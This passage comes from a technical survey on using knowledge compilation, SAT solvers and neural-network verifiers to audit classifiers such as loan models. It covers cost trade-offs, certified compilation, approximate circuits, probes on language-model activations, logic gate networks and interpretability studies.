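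*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solutions must be connected sets of nodes. A natural encoding uses on the order of $n\log n$ variables instead of $n$, which pushes the new running time above $2^n$. Audits can have the same difficulty because a CNF for a neural network or random forest usually contains extra variables for neurons or votes, and the algorithm's running time depends on all of the variables. If the variables far outnumber the features, trying every input may be faster.

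### Counting without compiling

The expander CNFs have two literals per clause and the triangle CNFs have three, so the new algorithms work on both. They can count the satisfying inputs of either kind of CNF with $n$ features in $2^{o(n)}$ time, although every DNNF for these CNFs has size $2^{\Omega(n)}$. For large enough $n$, computing the count takes less time than writing down any such DNNF.

Huang and Darwiche showed that when a program counts by exhaustive search, the record of its search is a circuit. If that circuit is a DNNF, the search takes at least as many steps as the circuit has nodes, so it takes exponential time on the expander CNFs no matter how the program chooses its variables.

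*Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) explains that the new algorithms replace a dense CNF, one with many clauses per variable, with other formulas that have the same total count. They output a number, not a circuit that can be used for further queries. To get the count for another group of applicants, an auditor would have to fix that group's features and run the whole algorithm again.

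These asymptotic results do not help with any formula that an auditor could write down. The exponent in OpenAI's bound is $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ times an unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent at 65,536 variables would be exactly $n$, no better than trying every input. It would fall to $n/2$ only at $2^{256}$ variables. The actual thresholds are far higher. Szeider calculated that the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. For the faster algorithm in the appendix, the threshold is $2^{131071}$, as mentioned earlier. For Anthropic's approach, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same general design beats the best older methods on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

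## When compilation pays and how an auditor can trust it

An auditor with only one question rarely needs to compile the model. A SAT solver or a neural-network verifier can often answer the question directly, but it has to start again for the next one. Whether compilation is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how many questions the auditor has.

### The break-even point

Let $C$ be the time it takes to compile a model, $q$ the time per question on the compiled circuit, and $s$ the time per question with a solver. Answering $N$ questions takes $C+Nq$ with compilation and $Ns$ without, so compilation saves time if

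$$N>\frac{C}{s-q}.$$

Suppose that compiling a lender's model takes ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, and that each question takes 2 seconds with a solver and 0.01 seconds on the circuit. Compilation then saves time overall if the audit requires at least 18,091 questions. The greedy algorithm for finding a sufficient reason requires one question per feature, so with 30 features, an audit reaches that number by explaining 604 decisions.

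If the lender retrains the model, the auditor has to compile it again. With $v$ versions, compilation saves time only if $N(s-q)>vC$:

| Audit | Solver | Compilation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions about one version | 5.6 hours | 10.0 hours |
| 120,000 questions about one version | 66.7 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 10,000 questions about each of 12 versions | 66.7 hours | 120.3 hours |

The last two audits ask equally many questions, but monthly retraining makes compilation the slower choice.

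$C$ is hard to predict. Ji and Darwiche's compiler took one second per class on one forest of 100 trees and almost an hour on a forest of 25. If a solver needed a tenth of a second per question, compilation would save time after about ten questions for the larger forest and about 33,000 for the smaller. An auditor who can't predict $C$ can divide computing time equally between the compiler and the solver until the circuit is ready or the questions run out. This takes at most twice as long as the faster of the two choices, provided questions take no longer on the circuit than with the solver.

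For counting, compilation should save time after only a handful of questions. The record of an exhaustive counting search is itself a circuit, so a single count takes roughly as long as compiling, which makes $s$ about as large as $C$. Sundermann, Raab and colleagues (2023) measured a median of 3.9 questions in *Exploiting d-DNNFs for Repetitive Counting Queries on Feature Models*. Their formulas describe which combinations of options are valid for products such as cars and operating systems, with up to 62,482 options. At least one compiler finished within 30 minutes for 55 of the 62 formulas.

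They then counted, for every option, the valid products that include it. This took 2.8 minutes for all 55 formulas with compilation, and would have taken an estimated 67 hours with the fastest counting programs. One formula accounts for 58 of those hours, so the typical saving is much smaller. On a smaller task, with at most 250 counts per formula, the times were 3.7 minutes with compilation and 44 minutes without. Product formulas may be easier to compile than classifiers, so an auditor can't use these figures to predict how long a random forest will take. But the reason for the low break-even point applies to classifiers too. An auditor who wants approval rates for many groups should try compiling first, and one who wants to check a few rules should start with a solver.

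### Answering one question at a time

To check a rule on a random forest, a SAT solver takes the forest's CNF encoding, adds the conditions that would break the rule, and searches for a satisfying assignment. If it finds one, the auditor has an example of an applicant for whom the rule fails. If none exists, the rule holds. Whenever the search reaches a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a *learned clause* that rules out that combination in the rest of the search. Learned clauses are a major reason solvers are often fast in practice.

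Boosted trees are harder to encode because their votes have different weights. Marques-Silva reports that researchers first used SMT solvers, which can handle arithmetic as well as logic, and later MaxSAT solvers, which maximise the total weight of the clauses they satisfy. A MaxSAT solver can find the highest score that a refusal could get once certain entries are fixed. If that score is too low for a refusal, the fixed entries guarantee approval.

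In 2024, Marques-Silva reported that solvers could efficiently explain decision lists, random forests and other tree ensembles. He considered it a major drawback of compilation that it works only for models of limited size. Medium-sized and large neural networks remained difficult for solvers too. One workaround is to ask only for entries that guarantee the decision among inputs close to the applicant's. Existing robustness-testing tools can answer this narrower question, but the guarantee no longer covers everyone who shares those entries.

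Neural-network verifiers usually work with bounds. In the network for the loan classifier, three clause neurons compute D + I − 1, E − D and G − D, and each outputs 1 if its total is at least zero. To check whether the network can approve anyone with neither a sufficient income nor a job, a verifier sets I and E to false, which makes the totals D − 1, −D and G − D. Each total can reach zero on its own, so the bounds don't exclude an approval. The verifier then splits the problem on the value of D. If D is false, the first total is −1, and if D is true, the second is −1. At least one neuron outputs 0 in both cases, so the network never approves such an applicant.

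Splitting on a feature works in this small example, but verifiers for ReLU networks often split on whether a neuron is active. The number of cases can grow exponentially, but good bounds keep it small by settling many cases at once. Unlike compilers, verifiers can work directly with continuous inputs, without dividing them into intervals.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how well this currently works. The networks in the July 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Many questions concerned robustness, such as whether any small change to an image's pixels can alter its label. Others asked whether a collision-avoidance system for aircraft gives acceptable advice, whether a larger input always produces a larger output, or whether a controller keeps a system safe from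 every state in a given range. One set of networks encoded random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much like the networks in the hardness proofs.

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Time limits were short, for example 116 seconds per problem for the aircraft networks. Many of the competition's networks are far larger than any that researchers have compiled in full, but most problems cover only a small region of inputs. An auditor's question about all possible applicants may be much harder.

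The 94% also depends on which problems people submitted. Some submitters had removed the easiest cases, and the participating teams voted on what to include in the main track. A more systematic test behind one of the benchmarks used 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to make such properties easier to prove. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the questions overall and 14% for the worst network. An average time per question can therefore be misleading, since a few questions may never get an answer. In contrast, the size of a compiled circuit limits the time every supported query takes.

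Auditors can also pose more of their questions to verifiers than before. The competition introduced a new version of its standard format that lets one question refer to several networks, or to the same network several times. An auditor needs this to compare two versions of a model, or to compare the decisions for two applicants who differ only in group membership. But the competition's tools only determine whether a property holds, so they don't provide approval rates.

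### Making compilation and queries cheaper

Dividing the work among many processors can reduce $C$. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler called dkc that splits a formula into mutually exclusive cases and sends each case to a different worker. For the loan classifier, one worker could compile the case without a past default and another the case with one. An OR gate then joins the two results.

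Each worker keeps its part of the circuit in memory, since the whole circuit might not fit on one machine. To count approvals, the coordinating program adds up the workers' counts.

Xu and colleagues tested dkc on formulas from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with 15 minutes per formula:

| Compiler | Formulas compiled |
|---|---|
| d4, an ordinary compiler | 76 |
| dkc, 1 worker | 69 |
| dkc, 2 workers | 83 |
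| dkc, 8 workers | 96 |
| dkc, 127 workers | 113 |

With 127 workers, dkc compiled about 50% more formulas than d4. That gain is useful but modest for so much extra hardware, which is expected because difficulty can grow exponentially. dkc was slower than d4 on some formulas, probably because splitting the problem interferes with the order in which d4 would have chosen the variables. If the auditor pays for processor time, $C$ should include the time used by all the workers. For example, 127 workers running for ten minutes use about 21 hours of processor time.

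Distribution can increase $q$, too. In a test with 1,000 queries per circuit, many batches took longer on the distributed circuit because sending messages between machines took more time than computing the answers. Distribution began to speed up counting when a batch took more than about a second on one machine. Distributed compilation is therefore most useful for circuits that would otherwise be too slow to build or too large to store.

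Simplifying the formula before compilation can reduce both $C$ and $q$. Lagniez and Lonca (2025), in *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing*, tried several methods on 1,425 formulas, with an hour for each. Removing redundant clauses and literals let d4 compile only 8 more formulas than with no preprocessing. Removing variables that the formula defines in terms of others as well raised the gain to 55, or 47 if the method had to follow a fixed variable order. Sampling and listing satisfying inputs also became faster, by up to about ten times on some circuits.

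The features determine every vote in a random forest, so the vote variables in its encoding are defined in this way. This makes the method promising for audits, although the benchmarks were not classifiers. The auditor should keep every feature that a later question might fix, because one cannot condition a circuit directly on a variable it no longer contains.

Some simplifications that work well for SAT solvers give wrong counts. They preserve only whether a formula has a satisfying input, so they may replace (A or B), which has three satisfying inputs, with "true", which has four. An auditor who reuses a SAT solver's preprocessing for counting has to turn these steps off.

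### Does the circuit match the model?

Compilers contain bugs, and a correct calculation on the wrong circuit doesn't help an auditor. Sundermann and colleagues compared the counts from several programs. Counts from the compiler dSharp differed from the consensus in 55% of cases, and those from the counting program sharpSAT differed in 15%. Most of dSharp's errors seem to come from its counting, because only 0.5% of the results differed when another program counted on dSharp's circuits. However, that figure was 5.8% in a second experiment with other queries.

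Checking a circuit against the CNF it came from is an equivalence problem, and only one direction is easy. An auditor can confirm that every input the circuit accepts satisfies the CNF by running a clausal entailment test for each clause. It is hard to confirm that the circuit accepts every input that satisfies the CNF. Suppose a bug deletes the right branch of the loan circuit, leaving (not-D and I). The circuit still passes the entailment test for all three clauses, but an auditor who relied on it would conclude that group membership never matters.

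Deciding whether a CNF and a decision-DNNF are equivalent is coNP-complete. Capelli, Lagniez and Marquis (2021), in *Certifying Top-Down Decision-DNNF Compilers*, avoid this difficulty by making the compiler save evidence of its work. Their certificate consists of the circuit and two additions:

- For each gate except the output, it marks the connection that the compiler made when it first created the gate. Following these marks to the output shows which variables the compiler had fixed at that point, and hence which clauses remained.
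- It lists the learned clauses that the compiler used, with a proof that each one follows from the CNF.

The checker starts with the easy test and then looks at every "no" leaf, where the values fixed so far must violate a clause of the CNF or a learned clause. In the correct loan circuit, the path "past default, no job" ends in "no" because it violates (not-D or E). In the faulty circuit, every applicant with a past default goes straight to "no". The clauses E and G remain at that point, and neither is violated yet, so the checker rejects the circuit.

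Compilers save time by reusing a gate when the same remaining problem comes up again, so the checker confirms that the remaining clauses were the same each time. If the compiler used learned clauses, the checker must also confirm that every gate except the "no" leaves is satisfiable. Otherwise, a learned clause could make part of the problem look contradictory when it isn't.

All these checks take polynomial time in the combined size of the CNF, the circuit and the certificate. This doesn't contradict the coNP-completeness result, because the certificate can be exponentially large. For example, an unsatisfiable CNF compiles to "false", but the proof that it is unsatisfiable may be very long.

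Capelli and colleagues added certificates to d4 and tested the result on 703 formulas. The original d4 compiled 584 within an hour, and the certifying version compiled 580. The checker confirmed 469 of those 580 circuits. For another 69, the existing program that checks proofs of learned clauses crashed, and the remaining 42 checks exceeded an hour. Certified circuits took up a median of 1.94 times as much space as ordinary ones, and at most 88,409 times as much. Compiling and checking together usually took less than twice as long as compiling alone. In the earlier example, doubling $C$ would raise the break-even point from 18,091 questions to 36,181.

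The checker could contain a bug. In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote a checker and a counting program in the proof language Lean 4 and proved both correct. Their method handled all but the largest circuits that d4 produced for formulas from a recent competition. *count-catcher* (2026) turns a counting certificate into a Lean theorem about a formula defined inside Lean rather than read from a separate file. An auditor could in principle combine such a theorem with a Lean proof that the formula correctly encodes the classifier.

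The encoding of the model as a CNF needs its own check, because a certificate only shows that the circuit matches the CNF. If the program that wrote the CNF reversed one comparison in one tree, the circuit will reproduce the error. Comparing the model's and circuit's outputs on many inputs can reveal such mistakes but can't rule them out.

Some compilers build a circuit directly from a neural network or a forest, without a CNF, so these certificates don't apply to them. An auditor can instead encode the model separately and use a SAT solver to search for an input on which the model and the circuit disagree. Capelli and colleagues mention this kind of comparison as an alternative that may need less space than a certificate, but nobody can guarantee how long it will take. The auditor can also compile the model again with an independent program and compare the circuits, which takes roughly as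 much computation as the first compilation.

The same problem arises when a solver or verifier claims that a property holds. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed program gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and an unfinished entry gave 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI system write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require programs to prove their claims that a property holds.

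Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations, so different software can produce different decisions for an input very close to the boundary. The competition's organisers fixed the software version for checking counterexamples. An auditor should likewise record the software and hardware on which the deployed model runs.

### Who should compile, and with what access

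What an auditor can prove depends on what the developer hands over:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Permission to run the model | That a rule fails, by finding an example |
| A compiled circuit as well | Exact facts about the circuit, which may differ from the model on untested inputs |
| The CNF and a certificate as well | That the circuit matches the CNF |
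| The weights or trees as well | That the CNF matches the model, so the exact facts apply to the model too |

SobolBox, another program in the 2026 competition, treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on well-spread inputs, then searches near the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs. Its counterexamples are valid, but its developer acknowledges that it can wrongly report that a property holds, because the search may miss the true extremes. Access to the weights therefore matters most when an auditor has to confirm that something never happens.

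A developer may prefer to send only a circuit and keep the weights secret, but anyone with the circuit can work out every decision the model makes. A certificate is useless without the CNF, and the CNF for a random forest contains every path of every tree. An independent auditor bound by confidentiality could inspect the circuit, certificate and CNF without making them public.

An auditor who compiles the model doesn't have to trust the developer's compiler, but needs the weights or trees, the rules for turning raw data into features, and enough computing power. It often makes more sense for the developer to compile and the auditor to check the result. The developer then does the heavy computation, including any failed attempts, while the auditor's work grows only polynomially with the size of the certificate. This also gives the developer a reason to choose a model that is easy to compile.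 The auditor still needs the weights to check the encoding.

Under either arrangement, the auditor must check that the audited model is the one in use. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can show whether the deployed file is identical to the audited one. The auditor also needs access to the running system to confirm that it uses this file and that no later step overrides its decisions. The auditor can also compare logged decisions with the circuit's answers, where even one mismatch shows that something differs.

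## Approximate, partial and built-in tractability

Even with full access to the weights, nobody can compile a large language model into a circuit that covers all its inputs. An auditor can instead compile an approximation of the model or only part of it. A developer can also design a model to be easier to check.

### Why large models are hard to compile

One obstacle is the number of possible inputs. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. But each token can be written as a binary number with 16 yes/no features, so the whole text takes only 1,600, and the number of texts alone doesn't rule out a small circuit.

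Depth and width are a bigger problem. A compiler has to track the totals of all neurons that share features, and a language model has thousands of neurons in each of many layers. It also uses *attention*, in which each token's representation draws on those of other tokens. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, point out that earlier methods for turning networks into logic needed one factor of every multiplication to be a fixed weight, but in attention both factors depend on the text.

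Real-valued arithmetic is another obstacle, because computers round the results. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes small networks that a language model wrote to follow exact specifications. In exact arithmetic, one of them computes income tax to within 2.1 cents of the official schedule for every income up to $2 million. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, its result for single filers can only be guaranteed to be within $1.90, mainly because the network loses precision when it adds 30 at one point and cancels it later.

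Finally, a better compiler would not help with properties that nobody can state as a formula. "Does group membership ever change the decision?" is a precise question because group membership is an input and the decision is an output. Nobody has a comparable definition of "harmful". An auditor could train a second classifier to recognise harmful text and ask whether the language model can ever produce text that this classifier flags. But a proof that the model can't would cover only what the classifier counts as harmful, including its mistakes.

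### Circuits that are allowed some errors

An auditor who cannot compile a function $f$ could compile a simpler function $g$ that usually gives the same answer. de Colnet and Mengel (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, distinguish two standards for such approximations. For an error level $\epsilon$ and a random input $x$, $g$ is a *weak* approximation of $f$ if

$$\Pr[f(x)\ne g(x)]\le\epsilon$$

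and a *strong* approximation if

$$\Pr[f(x)\ne g(x)]\le\epsilon\,\Pr[f(x)=1].$$

Suppose we delete the right branch of the loan circuit, which leaves (not-D and I). The reduced circuit is wrong on two of the 16 inputs, so it is a weak approximation with $\epsilon=2/16=1/8$. The original circuit approves six inputs, so the reduced circuit is a strong approximation with $\epsilon=2/6=1/3$.

Weak and strong approximation differ most for rare decisions. If a bank's model flags one transaction in a million as fraud, a circuit that never flags anything is an excellent weak approximation but not a strong approximation for any $\epsilon$ below 1.

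Approximation makes some classifiers much easier to compile. De Colnet and Mengel cite a 2011 proof that formulas testing whether a weighted sum stays within a limit have strong approximations as OBDDs when all inputs are equally likely. The size of these OBDDs is polynomial in the number of features and $1/\epsilon$, although exact OBDDs for some of the formulas are exponentially large. In 2020, Chubarian and Turán extended the result to naive Bayes classifiers in which each feature may also depend on one other feature.

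For other functions, allowing errors does not help. De Colnet and Mengel prove that for any fixed $\epsilon$ below one half, even 49%, there are functions whose weak approximations, which may be wrong on up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, all need d-DNNFs of exponential size. An error rate of one half is always achievable, because one of the two constant answers, "always yes" or "always no", is right on at least half of all inputs.

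Their other lower bound concerns functions from error-correcting codes that are easy to approximate weakly but not strongly. An input satisfies the function if it obeys all $m=n/100$ rules, each of which requires an even number of certain features to be true. When $n$ is large, so few inputs obey all the rules that "always no" is a good weak approximation. But for any fixed $\epsilon$ below 1, every strong approximation needs an exponentially large d-DNNF.

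The proof again counts the balanced, non-overlapping rectangles into which a d-DNNF divides its satisfying inputs. De Colnet and Mengel score each rectangle by the number of inputs it covers correctly minus the number it covers wrongly. They show that this score never exceeds the size of the largest error-free rectangle inside the rectangle, because every further correct input adds at least one wrong input. For well-chosen rules, an error-free rectangle covers at most a fraction $4/2^m$ of the function's satisfying inputs, so the circuit needs at least $(1-\epsilon)2^m/4$ gates.

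With $\epsilon=1/2$ and 10,000 features, the lower bound is about $10^{29}$ gates. With 1,000 features it is 128 gates, so the theorem does not rule out approximate circuits for classifiers of moderate size. The satisfying inputs of these functions are also easy to count exactly by solving linear equations, as with the odd-number rules in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*.

An approximate circuit affects each kind of audit answer differently. Suppose $g$ is a strong approximation of $f$ with $\epsilon$ below 1 and all inputs equally likely, and write #f for the number of inputs that $f$ approves:

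| Finding about the approximate circuit | What follows for the model |
|---|---|
| It approves #g inputs | #f differs from #g by at most ε × #f |
| It approves at least one input | The model approves at least one input |
| It approves nobody with a past default | The model may still approve some of them |
| All its approvals obey a rule | At most a share ε of the model's approvals break the rule |
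| It treats two groups alike | The model may not, since all the errors may concern one group |
| It is equivalent to the approximation of another version, h | The two versions disagree on at most ε × (#f + #h) inputs |

The original loan circuit approves four feature combinations inside the group and two outside it. The shortened circuit approves two inside and two outside, so none of the disparity appears in the approximation.

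Approximations that err in only one direction are more useful for proving that something never happens. If $g$ approves everyone $f$ approves, and possibly others, then any rule that holds for all of $g$'s approvals also holds for all of $f$'s. Deleting clauses from a CNF gives such a $g$. For example, deleting the clause (not-D or G) from the loan classifier's CNF gives the CNF of the revised classifier $h$. If an auditor shows that everyone $h$ approves has a job or a sufficient income, the same must be true of everyone $f$ approves. But $h$ also approves some past defaulters outside the group, and the auditor can't infer from this whether $f$ does. De Colnet and Mengel leave open how to define approximations with error guarantees that suit entailment.

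The auditor also has to establish how large $\epsilon$ is. Random tests can estimate a weak error rate, but ruling out all errors may take far too many examples. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study how many labelled examples it takes to certify that a learned model equals a target function. For networks of threshold gates with at least two layers, having just one gate more than necessary can make this number exponential in the number of inputs. It can remain exponential even if the certificate is allowed to miss polynomially many mistakes.

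### Compiling one component

An auditor can compile a small part of a model exactly instead of approximating the whole model. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) does this for *probes*, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether it is spam. The probes use features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts the activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

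Each feature is turned into yes/no inputs, such as whether it is active at the last token, at any token, or at two or more tokens. One of the three methods trains a logistic regression on these inputs, rounds the weights to whole numbers and uses chip-design software to produce an equivalent circuit. The method then replaces a gate with a constant or one of its inputs wherever the circuit stays accurate enough on validation data.

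On 24 tasks with the language model Gemma-2-9B, the best of the three methods gave these results with at most five gates per circuit:

| Probe | What it reads | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | one layer, last token | 83.84% |
| Probe on 16,384 autoencoder features | one layer, last token | 81.66% |
| Circuit of at most five gates | all 42 layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
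| Circuit of at most five gates | one layer, last token | 74.02% |

The small circuits come close to the larger probes only because they can choose features from the whole network. They did better than the 16,384-feature probe on tasks such as spam detection, where the answer depends on which concepts occur in the text. But they were 5.58 percentage points worse on tasks that require relating sentences to each other, such as recognising paraphrases.

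The circuits use 3.8 features on average, so an auditor can check every combination of active and inactive features by hand. Every possible text produces one of these combinations, so if a circuit flags every combination in which two given features are active, it will flag every text that activates both. The reverse does not hold, because a combination that the circuit fails to flag may never occur in a text.

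A complete analysis of the circuit also doesn't determine which texts activate the features, so an auditor can't conclude that the probe catches all harmful text or that the language model never produces any. Spanioli and David warn that the feature descriptions are machine-generated, sometimes vague and occasionally wrong, so people can misread even an exact rule.

### Compiling a region of inputs

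A circuit can also represent the whole model on a limited set of inputs, as BDD4BNN does for images close to a given image. If the circuit satisfies a rule on every input in the set, so does the model, though the rule may still fail on other inputs. If the circuit violates the rule on any input in the set, the rule is false for the model as a whole.

Such regions are usually tiny. Of the $10^{236}$ possible black-and-white images with 784 pixels, only about 80 million differ from a given image in at most three pixels. Covering all possible images would take at least $10^{228}$ regions of this size, so even thousands of successful local audits do not provide a general guarantee.

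Larger regions can together cover every input. For example, an auditor can divide all of a loan model's applicants into eight regions, one for each combination of answers to three yes/no features. The model may be easier to compile on each region than as a whole. For a language model, a region might consist of all versions of a prompt in which only the name and a few details vary. If there are only a few thousand versions and the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, the auditor can run the model on every version instead of compiling it.

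### Replacing the model with a simpler one

A *surrogate* is a simpler model that imitates the original. Li and colleagues built surrogates for two language models trained to classify text, DistilGPT2 and the first six layers of BERT. The surrogates consist of logic gates and small whole-number additions and comparisons.

In these circuits, every token has one of a limited number of states. At each layer, rules determine a token's next state from its current state and the states and codes of the tokens that attention selects. To avoid multiplying two activations, the circuit gives tokens short codes and looks up the score for each pair of codes in a small table. At the end, each true condition adds whole-number votes for the classes. Li and colleagues fit these rules layer by layer, starting from the output, using only training examples that the original model classifies correctly.

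An auditor can follow each of the circuit's decisions exactly. For example, the circuit classified the tweet "So exhausted I could cry" as sad mainly because of votes linked to "exhausted" and "cry". The word "exhausted" has the same code as "feel", "feeling" and "alone".

The conversion can stop after any number of layers. For BERT, the averages over five tasks were:

| Layers converted | Accuracy | Agreement with the original |
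|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 77.0% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 77.6% |
| 6 | 70.9% | 76.1% |

A logistic regression using only word counts reached about 67.5% on the same tasks, so the complete circuit keeps only about a quarter of the original's advantage over that baseline.

The surrogate also disagrees with the original on 23.9% of test examples, which severely limits what an auditor can conclude from it. If the surrogate labels 30% of these texts as angry, the original could label anywhere between 6% and 54% of them as angry. Agreement may be lower on other kinds of text. The original may also make mistakes that the surrogate never makes. When the auditor finds a mistake in the surrogate, they can try the same example on the original, which may not repeat it.

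Even questions about the surrogate can be hard to answer. The method doesn't ensure that the circuit is decomposable or deterministic, so finding out whether any text leads to a certain decision may still require a long search. If the developer deploys the circuit instead of the original model, though, whatever the auditor proves about the circuit applies to the system in use. In this case, deploying the circuit would reduce accuracy by ten percentage points.

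### Models built from logic gates

Developers can also train a model made of logic gates directly. In a *logic gate network*, every gate takes two inputs and computes one of the 16 Boolean functions of two variables. During training, each gate outputs a weighted mixture of all 16, so the usual training methods can adjust the weights. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight.

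Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained logic gate networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets about income, credit, law school and criminal justice. To test for fairness, they gave a SAT solver two copies of a network and had it search for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, but get different decisions, one of them with confidence above a chosen threshold. If no such pair exists, no decision above that threshold depends on the attribute.

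They then searched for the lowest threshold at which this holds. With a limit of eight hours, they found it for every network on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, German Credit, which has the most features (16), the search timed out for most networks with more than 100 gates per layer. The guarantee does not cover decisions below the threshold.

The loss in accuracy seems small on these datasets. Kresse and colleagues report accuracies similar to those of ordinary networks in earlier work on fairness verification. In one comparison on a census income dataset, the best networks, which had 300 gates in the last layer, averaged 83.4% accuracy. Enlarging that layer raised accuracy but made verification much slower.

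Harder tasks need far more gates. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports 98.92% accuracy on handwritten digits with 16,000 gates, compared with at most 900 in the networks that Kresse and colleagues verified. Training the connections as well as the gates cut the number of gates needed for similar accuracy almost 50-fold. The networks for small colour photographs in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) have 12,000 or 128,000 gates in every layer.

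Adding gates does not always improve accuracy. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* that accuracy on such photographs levelled off as they widened a network, because many of the added groups of gates computed nearly the same thing. Sending each image to one of several specialised sets of gates made the groups more varied and improved accuracy. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* presents a design that keeps improving as layers are added, while two earlier designs generally level off or get worse.

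Logic gate networks remove the problem of real-valued arithmetic, but they are not a queryable language in the sense of the knowledge compilation map. Their gates can form any circuit, including any CNF, so deciding whether a network ever returns "yes" is NP-complete. A developer who wants guaranteed fast answers has to train a more restricted model, such as a decision tree or an OBDD.

### Probabilistic circuits

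A *probabilistic circuit* computes the probability of an input instead of a yes/no decision. It consists of additions and multiplications. In the most common types, the inputs of each multiplication share no variables, as in a decomposable circuit. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* explains that many older probability models have this form, including hidden Markov models, which describe sequences such as text.

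These circuits make it easy to sum over unknown features. Suppose a lender has a probabilistic circuit for applicants' features and whether they repay, and an applicant leaves the employment question blank. One pass through the circuit gives the probability of the applicant's known features together with repayment, summed over both possible employment answers. A second pass gives the same for default. From these two probabilities, the lender can calculate the model's exact probability of repayment without guessing the missing answer.

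But audit questions can become hard again when a cut-off is used to turn this probability into a decision. Even for naive Bayes classifiers, which are among the simplest probabilistic circuits, it can be hard to find out whether changing a person's group membership would ever change the decision.

### Tractable models alongside language models

None of these models can replace a general-purpose language model, but they can work alongside one. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 small circuits at once on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and the language model kept 97–98% of its normal speed. Some of the circuits were artificial, so the test measured only computational overhead. When such circuits are used as monitors, a known rule determines every alarm, but the alarms can still be wrong.

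A probabilistic circuit can also steer what a language model writes. Suppose a bank requires every rejection letter to mention the right to appeal. The developer trains a hidden Markov model on letters from the language model. Before each new token $w$, the system computes

$$p(w\mid \text{text, rule})\;\propto\;p_{\text{LM}}(w\mid \text{text})\times p_{\text{HMM}}(\text{rule}\mid \text{text},w).$$

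The first factor is the language model's probability that the next token is $w$. The second is the hidden Markov model's probability that the finished letter will obey the rule if the next token is $w$. If the letter has not yet mentioned an appeal, the language model might give a probability of 0.9 to ending it and 0.1 to continuing with "You". Ending the letter would break the rule, so the second factor for that option is 0, and the system continues with "You".

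Every letter the system finishes therefore obeys the rule, even if the hidden Markov model imitates the language model poorly. Poor imitation only makes the letters less natural. The method requires a rule that a simple program can check token by token, such as one requiring a particular phrase. It can't ensure that the letter is accurate, and a rule against "harmful" letters would again need a formula.

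A language model can also produce a small model for others to check. *Spec2Weights* certifies twelve of its networks as exactly correct, including one that never loses at tic-tac-toe. Checking also revealed that the first version of a network for finding the day of the week was off by one day for every date. The certificates don't cover the language model that wrote the networks.

### Can people read compiled forms?

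A representation that a computer can query quickly may still be hard for people to understand. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested this with 25 participants recruited at MIT. Each answered 60 questions about software agents that drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game. Each question described a situation and gave the agent's rule for an action, and the participant decided whether the agent would take that action.

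The researchers translated the rules into several languages from the map, including CNF, DNF, d-DNNF and OBDD, and presented them as indented lists in English. Some agents behaved unreasonably, so participants could not rely on common sense.

Participants answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds on average. The subject matter affected accuracy, speed and confidence. Longer rules took more time and lowered confidence, but had no significant effect on accuracy. DNF, which many researchers consider especially readable, was not significantly better than the other forms on any measure. In interviews, 23 of the 25 participants said the phrase "none of" was particularly difficult.

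Only three effects of the languages' logical properties were statistically significant. Negating whole groups of conditions affected accuracy. Branching on one feature at a time, as in an OBDD, made answers slower, and decomposability increased confidence. The evidence for these effects is weak. The researchers tested six properties on three measures, and with 18 tests at the 5% level, about one significant result is expected by chance. None of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

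The study gives some reason to think that a small OBDD or d-DNNF is about as readable as a small DNF, but this does not extend to large circuits. Booth and colleagues had planned to include smooth d-DNNFs and explicit lists of satisfying inputs, but dropped both because people in the pilot studies were unwilling to work through such long rules. Participants also had to work out only one decision at a time. An auditor who wants to know whether a decision can ever occur would have to consider all situations at once, and the study did not test whether people can do that with any of these languages.
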